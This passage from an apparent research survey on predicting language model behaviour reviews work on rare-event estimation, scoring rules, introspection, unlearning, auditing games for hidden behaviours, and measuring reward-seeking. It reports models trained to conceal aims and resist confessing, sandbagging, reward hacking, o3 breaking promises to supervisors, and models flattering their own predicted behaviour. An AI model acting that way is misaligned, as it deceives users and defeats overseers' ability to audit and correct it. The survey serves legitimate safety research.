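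Two of their methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that make the token more likely, sample those prompts more often, and give each one less weight to correct for it. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations or logits without any example of the rare output. The better one splits each last-layer vector into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token.

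Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The other extrapolation method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a prompt that produces the behaviour. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fixed-length code that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but you can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. This bears on Hubinger's RSA-2048 objection, because someone who understood a model's internals might work out that a hidden trigger exists, and how rare it is, without being able to write a prompt that contains it. The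 experiments don't yet show that this is possible, since they only cover single tokens in tiny models and prompts whose tokens are independent of each other.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and tokens. Their method expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, just as one in a billion is one in ten multiplied by itself nine times over. It starts with many vectors typical of the model's last layer, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats until some produce it.

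The best method depended on the scoring rule. When the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, recombination did best, because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have for a real model.

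Chan worries that penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates encourages developers to exaggerate. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule would also ease this worry, because a forecaster still gets the best expected score for any single event by reporting an honest estimate.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

A behaviour can also be rare because a model usually answers a prompt well but occasionally answers it badly. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

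To estimate such rates from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make a version of the target that produces harmful answers more often. If the altered version is 2,000 times as likely as the target to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a case. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade that judge.

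Liu and colleagues leave the target unchanged and generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to compare the unfinished texts. They copy the few that seem to be heading towards harm and divide their statistical weight among the copies. Where many ordinary texts cluster together, they drop some and give their weight to the rest. On three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples.

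Single runs are less reliable than these averages suggest. In a test with a small story-writing model, a toxic continuation had a true probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. One version of the method averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07, larger than the average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a broader set of such tools from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

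### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast how bad the worst of many untried prompts will be. Their method is the closest to a prediction test. For each prompt in a small test set, they measured the probability that the model would respond with a particular bad output. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

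On that scale, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically gives a bad output with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

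Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their method's forecasts of the worst prompt, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

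These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts are of the same kinds, in the same proportions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that when a small sample lacks a rare and risky kind of prompt, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast comes out too low. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

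A better forecasting formula can't help if a model's behaviour on common prompts contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models so that the forecast would be accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new prompts about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. This training is an early example of how developers could build the more predictable models Turner hoped for. But it works only for one chosen kind of failure, which the developer has to know about in advance.

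### How the scoring rule decides who passes

A test might have 300 prompts, ten of which ask the target to act as an agent. One predictor could be off by 0.06 nats on every prompt, while another is exactly right on 299 prompts but off by 10 nats on the remaining one, an agent prompt where it also gets the top token wrong.

| Scoring rule | Small error on every prompt | One large error |
|---|---|---|
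| Top token correct | about 86–97% | 99.7% |
| Average KL divergence (nats) | 0.06 | 0.033 |
| Average with half the weight on the ten agent prompts (nats) | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Largest error (nats) | 0.06 | 10 |

Top-token accuracy and average KL divergence both rank the predictor that made the dangerous mistake higher, and only that predictor would pass with a tolerance of 0.05 nats. The other two rules rank the steady predictor higher. Weighting works here because the examiner correctly guessed which prompts were important. It would make the comparison worse if the large error were on an unweighted prompt.

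The range for top-token accuracy comes from Felicio's measurements on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of top tokens that changed was usually between 0.13 and 0.565 times the square root of the KL divergence. At 0.05 nats, that means 3% to 13% of top tokens changed. For a single model, changing only the kind of text changed this multiplier by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. School maths problems had the lowest multipliers, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. The same tolerance in nats therefore allows different numbers of wrong top tokens on different kinds of prompt.

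Felicio recommends total variation for such comparisons, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It was close to the share of changed top tokens (the median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05). But it is even less sensitive to rare, severe errors, because it can't exceed 1 on any prompt, so one completely wrong forecast in 300 adds at most 0.0033 to the average. The logit distance gives more weight to unlikely tokens, but it is also averaged over prompts.

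Limiting the largest error comes closest to the worst-case guarantee that Hubinger wanted, but it covers only the prompts in the test. The limit is also hard for good predictors to meet. A predictor whose error exceeds 1 nat on just 1% of prompts has only a 5% chance of staying within 1 nat on every prompt in a test of 300.

Forecasts of a model's overall test score, which are easier to make, leave out even more. If two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, one could be right and the other wrong on as many as 400 of them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared models with their compressed versions and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. KL divergence correlated well with the number of flips.

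But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both shifted its outputs on maths problems by 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 percentage points while the other raised it by 4.8 points. Similarly, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar safety scores on a benchmark can differ by a factor of ten or more in their expected number of failures after release.

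### What a broad and strict test would catch

A better test would use several thousand prompts from every known use of the model, add unusual ones, reword many of them, and limit both the average error and the largest error. To pass, a team would have to know a great deal about how the model normally behaves, at least where the next token or two are enough to show it. The team would know which requests the model starts to refuse, which common misconceptions it repeats, and how much its answers depend on the wording of a question. Knowing the statistics of web text wouldn't be enough, because developers train chatbots further after training them on web text, and the further training strongly affects how they respond.

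The team would also know a good deal about the preferences the model expresses. Jones and colleagues asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which would increase the model's power or keep it from being shut down, and varied the instructions describing its job. A prediction test can score these choices directly because each depends on the probability of a single answer. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in open-ended situations.

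An examiner could make the test stricter by searching for mistakes. If the team submits a procedure for making forecasts, the examiner can use importance sampling to look for prompts where the forecast is off by more than 1 nat. That would reveal many errors that a random sample of a few thousand prompts would miss, including some that occur once in a million prompts. It would still miss a trigger that no search can find, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

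## Can one predict a model well while learning little about that model?

A team with the right tools could pass even a broad and strict prediction test without understanding the target model at all. It could secretly run the target, or train a student model on the target's outputs and submit the student's probabilities. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out that an "explanation" that copied a model's weights would allow perfect prediction but explain almost nothing.

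### Copies and lookup tables

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence, because it only looks up its replies. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on more than how it behaves.

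A table of the same kind could predict a language model if it had a row for each prompt, listing the model's next-token probabilities. Someone using the table could pass any prediction test by looking up each prompt, while knowing nothing else about the model.

Nobody could build this table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rows for ten-token prompts alone would contain about 5 × 10⁵¹ probabilities, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. An examiner could therefore rule out the table by limiting the predictor's size. But a copy of the target is far smaller than the table, and a student can be smaller still. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, for example, fit on an ordinary hard drive. To rule out copies and students too, the examiner would have to set the limit at something like a hundred pages of notes.

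A time limit would also help if the team had no computer, because it would rule out calculating the model's output by hand. GPT-3 uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a person doing one step a second would need about 11,000 years to calculate one next-token distribution. Turner's rule that developers may use only helpers they can already predict serves the same purpose by limiting their tools.

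Success under limits like these would show that the team had found some general patterns, since a hundred pages can't list the answers to prompts nobody has seen. But those patterns could be facts about the world, or about AI models in general, that predict this model because it is like the others.

### Knowing the subject instead of the model

Cleo Nardo argued in *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?* that facts about the world are usually more useful for predicting the model's output than facts about the model. Nardo rewrote a scene from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* so that Caesar refuses to go to the Senate on the day of his murder, and asked how GPT-4 would continue it. Knowledge of Shakespeare's plays and Roman politics will help answer that question more than papers about transformers, which won't help at all. Similarly, someone trying to predict the moves of the chess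 program AlphaZero should study chess tactics rather than the program's search algorithm. For chemistry questions, Nardo advised asking an organic chemist what GPT-4 would answer, and asking the chemist again if the answer turned out to be wrong.

Nardo also gave an informal proof that such expertise is knowledge about GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 knows everything that any human knows. Then someone who knows a fact that no other human knows also knows something about GPT-4 that no other human knows, which is that GPT-4 knows this fact. The premise is too strong, but what a model has learned is one of the things people want to find out about it. However, a chemist's knowledge applies equally well to every model that has learned chemistry, so the chemist could predict both GPT-4 and a rival model without knowing how they differ.

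The claim was only about single prompts. Nardo thought the transformer architecture was the best thing to learn about for predicting behaviour across all prompts, since the architecture determines which regularities a model can pick up. Nardo also expected expert knowledge to be this useful only from roughly GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5.

One reader, an interpretability researcher, replied that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further on example answers and human ratings. The reader guessed that if that data were public, studying it would often be more useful than studying the initial training text.

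Another reader pointed to quirks caused by how developers prepare the text. GPT-3 struggled with rhymes and puns because of how its text was split into tokens, and it sometimes repeated whole paragraphs because the software that converted web pages into training text had repeated them. Someone who read some of the training text would notice the repeated paragraphs, but a Shakespeare scholar would have no reason to expect them.

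### Knowing AI assistants instead of one assistant

Anyone who has used several chatbots has a rough idea of how the next one will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well this kind of knowledge predicts a model's behavior, and whether models have any self-knowledge beyond it. They ran 12 models from six companies through nine evaluations and compared 15 ways of predicting the results. The 12 include three large models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, counted twice each because they were tested with and without reasoning.

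Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under various conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers an exam question correctly and a user then insists that a different answer is right. The conditions are 57 exam subjects, and the evaluation measures how often the model gives up its correct answer in each. Other evaluations cover discrimination in decisions about loans and jobs, lying under pressure, and whether an airline's customer service agent breaks company policy when a customer keeps pushing.

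Each method predicts a rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The score is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. The table shows average scores on conditions that Blandfort and Pawar held back for the final test.

| How the prediction is made | Average correlation |
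|---|---|
| The model predicts itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts AI agents in general from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model predicts itself from its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model (Claude Sonnet 4) predicts it from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model predicts itself from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts AI agents in general from the exact questions | 0.28 |
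| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models often denied that they would misbehave. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated at 0.20 with its behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models correlated at 0.37 with Llama's behaviour, although that average included no data from Llama.

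Asking a model about AI agents in general was about as accurate as asking it about itself, and the small difference (0.24 and 0.28) could be chance. The models' predictions about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 and 0.27). The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had read only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below the one they predicted for agents in general. Large models described themselves no more accurately than small ones, although the study couldn't rule out a modest improvement.

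The method in the last row never consults the target model, yet it beat every method that did. Its big advantage was that it used other models' measured results in the same conditions it had to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model, not as a standard that self-prediction must meet.

The estimate starts with r, the correlation between the target's rates and the average rates of the other models. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect predictor could only reach some ceiling c below 1. Dividing r by c corrects for this, and squaring the result gives the share of the reliable variation that the other models account for. The rest is the model-specific share:

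1 − (r/c)²

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the model-specific share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

This share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, here meaning choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points, and about 0.97 for policy violations by the airline agent. These figures are upper bounds, since some of the remainder may be quirks that a model could never report. They also depend on which other models are in the comparison, so Blandfort and Pawar use them only to rank the evaluations.

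Scores were highest on the evaluations where there was least to learn about any particular model. Using the average of the other models as the prediction scored 0.83 for exam accuracy and 0.89 for reward hacking, but −0.09 for the airline agent's violations. No method scored above 0.24 on those violations, though the scores are rough with only seven conditions. Running the target on slightly different prompts didn't help much. Blandfort and Pawar had another model invent similar scenarios and measured how the target behaved in them, but the results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the real evaluations. The exception was a set of scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, where this method scored 0.56, higher than any other method.

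A test like Chan's, in which developers forecast evaluation results, is therefore especially easy to pass with general knowledge. Turner's test is harder to pass this way because it scores whole distributions. Felicio's measurements suggest that even a 4-bit copy of the target would usually exceed a limit of 0.05 nats, and most other models presumably differ from the target much more.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

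Researchers face the same problem when they use prediction to grade explanations. In the experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, one network classifies texts, for instance by matching short biographies to professions. A language model called the simulator then tries to predict which class the first network chose, with the help of an explanation.

The researchers chose the test texts so that the network had classified half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. But simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations and no examples of the network's choices. To score that high, they had to match at least 40% of the network's errors. They must have made these errors independently, probably because the same texts misled both them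 and the network.

Adding explanations made little difference to simulators' scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another method's explanation listed only words that counted against "dentist", such as "professor" and "scholarship". Simulators scored an average of 0.712 with either method. Telling a simulator explicitly to imitate the network generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't easily solve the task itself.

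An obvious remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator can't just solve the task. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing what the labels stand for. The researchers made up an explanation that only linked labels to words, such as "Class 0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method they tested, even though it contained no information about how the network chose between classes.

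These results show that a high score can be almost entirely due to information the predictor already had. They don't prove that the simulators didn't use the explanations, and one of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't show the same small gains.

Mills and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in 2023. They noticed that a calculus textbook would help someone predict any model that usually gets calculus right, even though the book contains nothing about the model. So they used yes-or-no questions without objective answers, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and seeking power. For each of two small target models, GPT-4 read the model's answers to ten similar questions and then forecast the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new one.

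Always forecasting the target's average answer gave an average KL divergence of 0.15 for one target and 0.17 for the other. GPT-4's forecasts from ten examples reduced these to 0.10 and 0.08. Mills and colleagues then added four kinds of explanation in turn, including lists of the words that mattered most and the target's own account of its reasoning. None reliably improved the forecasts, and the average divergence stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

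GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 the formula's weights, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.16. So the other explanations probably contained little to help anyone predict the targets. Ten people who took part of the same test didn't clearly benefit from them either, and they predicted the target less well than GPT-4 did.

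*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found a larger effect, but mostly when the predictors were language models. It showed predictors GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. When 28 volunteers also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

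When language models acted as predictors, explanations raised the accuracy of weak ones by about 30 percentage points and of strong ones by 15, on average over three models that explained themselves. The strong predictors gained less because they were already fairly accurate. The improvement therefore depends as much on what the predictor knew beforehand as on the explanation. Some explanations also misled people. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

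### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model may be able to predict itself using information that no outsider has. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and that its training data neither contains nor implies. They trained a model to predict simple properties of its own answers, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. Their summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, reports that the first model also kept predicting itself accurately after they deliberately changed its behaviour. They had no success with complex tasks or tasks unlike those in training.

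Other experiments support the idea that models have some special access to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations contained more information about how it would behave, even when the other models were stronger. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A trained model's explanations often matched its own behaviour better than that of the models it had learned to explain.

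Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models have access to their internal states. Lindsey used activation steering to add a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have revealed it. This is good evidence of some unreliable access to internal states, but detecting an injected concept is very different from predicting one's own behavior.

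The advantage that Binder and colleagues found also has more mundane explanations. In the comments on the summary *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one reader asked whether linear regression would count as introspective too, since one linear model will predict another better than a different kind of model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly objects that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another simply because the two had different training data. There may also be no advantage without special training. Another comment on the summary mentions that GPT-3.5 without that training predicted its own behaviour less well than Llama-70B did.

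*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

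Even if the advantage is real, it may not amount to knowledge in the sense that matters here. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires that a model have privileged access and also monitor the process that produces its decision, not just recall a fact about itself that it picked up in training. A model that predicts the second word of its own answer might do neither. It could start computing the answer and read off the word, which would be another way of running the target.

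Blandfort and Pawar found that this kind of self-prediction can improve a great deal on its own. Using Binder and colleagues' method, they trained four models on 30,000 questions about the models' own next responses. The table shows how often the models were right about single responses to new prompts, and how well their descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour in the evaluations.

| Model | Single responses predicted correctly | Correlation of self-description with behaviour |
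|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

A model can get much better at predicting what it will say next while learning almost nothing about how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the model's next response to a prompt is already present in its activations for that prompt, so training only has to connect it to the model's prediction. A tendency across many prompts isn't present in any single computation.

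They also trained models directly on records of their tendencies. This worked for the kinds of behaviour in the records but didn't carry over broadly to others. The training also changed the models' behaviour, most of all in Llama-3.3-70B, whose new predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

### Scoring what a predictor knows about this model

A prediction test meant to show that a team knows a particular model should measure how much better the team's forecasts are than a baseline that uses no information specific to that model. The baseline can use information about the subject of the prompts and how other models respond to them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes much the same standard for introspection, under which a model must judge its own state better than another model could from the same prompt and output.

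A simple score of this kind is

1 − (KL divergence of the team's forecasts) / (KL divergence of the baseline's forecasts).

The score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the target model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, while other models give them 0.95 and 0.05 on average. A baseline that forecasts this average is off by 0.324 nats. A team that knows that the target often confuses the two cities might forecast 0.8 and 0.2, which would be off by 0.028 nats and score 0.91.

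Now suppose the test has nine more prompts, on which all the models agree exactly. The baseline's average error is then 0.032 nats, so it would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.05 nats even though it missed the one thing that sets the target apart. An examiner should therefore include many prompts on which models disagree. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* similarly recommends including extra cases where the network is wrong. The examiner should also estimate how much there is to learn about the target beyond what the other models already show. A team that fails to beat the baseline on exam accuracy may still be well informed, because the other models already account for nearly everything on that evaluation.

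The baseline determines what kind of knowledge a good score is evidence of. A team that beats the average of unrelated models may only know how one company's models usually behave. To show that it knows what is new about the latest model, the team has to beat a forecast that the model will behave exactly like its predecessor. Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 that this can be hard even for people who can run the new model.

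A near-copy of the target would still score almost 1, so the examiner would also need the limits on size, time and tools. A team also gets no credit for knowing important facts that are true of every model. If all chatbots abandon correct answers when a user pushes back, a team that expects this of the target knows something the target's users should hear about, but that knowledge doesn't improve its score over the baseline. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to see the raw error too, since a fault is just as harmful to users when other chatbots share it.

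## Which facts can a model's ordinary outputs fail to show?

A team that beats a good baseline knows how the target model differs from other models on the test prompts. The team could still be wrong about what the target would do after a little more training, or about why it behaves as it does. Two models can have nearly the same next-token distributions but differ in both respects. Researchers have built such models to see what people can find out about them.

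### Abilities that a model has stopped showing

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove an ability from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual methods train the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while staying good at everything else. Ideally, the resulting model would produce the same outputs as one that never saw the unwanted material.

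Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether reaching this ideal would be enough. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token distributions on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence was close to zero. For comparison, they trained a new network with random weights to copy the oracle in the same way. All three models now responded to Korean like a model that had never learned it.

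Next, Lee and colleagues trained all three on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly. The new network learned much more slowly, at about the same speed as the oracle. The same thing happened at every learning rate they tried, and in another experiment that used multiplication and division instead of Korean. Copying the oracle had changed the bilingual model's behavior, but had apparently left much of its knowledge of Korean in its weights.

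These outputs matched only approximately, and KL divergence can be small despite large errors on rare tokens. Perhaps an exact forecast would have revealed the Korean. But even exact agreement doesn't guarantee that two models learn at the same speed. Suppose the earlier pair of networks, one multiplying by 2 and then 3 and the other by 6 and then 1, are both trained to output 7 instead of 6 for the input 1. Training changes each multiplier in proportion to the other one, because the other one determines how strongly it affects the output. With a step size of 0.01, the first network's multipliers become 2.03 and 3.02, so its output rises to 6.13. The second network's become 6.01 and 1.06, so its output rises to 6.37, almost three times the first network's increase from the same example.

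Lee and colleagues used their finding to make unlearning last. They suppressed an ability with a standard method, then trained a new network with random weights on the suppressed model's outputs. The new network copied the wanted behaviour but relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the material. They also tried a version that takes less computation, in which they only partly scrambled the suppressed model's weights before repairing it with the same kind of training. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining takes. The results were mixed on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge but also lowered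 scores on a general knowledge test by about 5%.

Someone who could only predict these models' outputs would have had no reason to expect them to relearn at different speeds, but anyone who knew how they had been made could have guessed which would relearn fastest.

### Aims and habits that auditors have to find

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret aim or habit, and others try to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. Human teams can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to audit.

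Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached to it. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. By the study's generous standard, it succeeded if any guess was right.

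| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many openings for the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many user messages written by the target model itself | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the target model to continue | 58.0% |

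Access to the models' internals helped less than better prompts. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. A model's training affected the success rate more than most tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

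One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in conversation because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When the investigator had the target write the user's messages, the target wrote messages from made-up users who said they worked there. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Someone who accurately predicted the model's responses to thousands of ordinary prompts could have missed the behaviour.

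Investigators also missed behaviours that were clearly visible. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. A person could correctly predict every enthusiastic reply and still make the same mistake.

Searching harder for suspicious outputs also produces false alarms. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that when prompts were extreme, even unmodified models gave some answers that looked like signs of a secret loyalty. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. Auditors who weren't allowed to train the models classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't hiding anything (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*,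 2025).

### Two motives that produce the same behaviour

The hidden behaviours in these audits show up once someone finds the right prompt. A hidden motive is harder to find if it usually leads to good behaviour. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model might be trying to do what its developers want or to get a high score from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

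Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these motives by changing what models believe about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy tends to use the style the grader prefers in that copy's documents.

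Højmark and colleagues could have put the preferences in the prompt, but the model might not have believed them, or might have recognised a test and done whatever it thought the testers wanted. They had tried documents about a single authority, but these didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The documents therefore have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences.

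To check the method, the researchers trained each of three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task.

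| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The rate dropped to 9% because the model believed that the grader would reward honesty, even though the documents it had read said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who could forecast the earlier rate exactly might have thought that the model simply cared more about finishing tasks than about promises, which would not easily explain the drop.

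The same method showed that the late versions sided more with the grader on coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. Documents full of talk about honesty may also make a model more honest in general, although that wouldn't explain the gap between the two copies. The method can't distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect some other goal, because both do what they think a grader rewards while it is present.

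### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Outputs can also contain information about a model that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. The student is the same model without the instruction about cats. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student may say cats much more often than it did before training.

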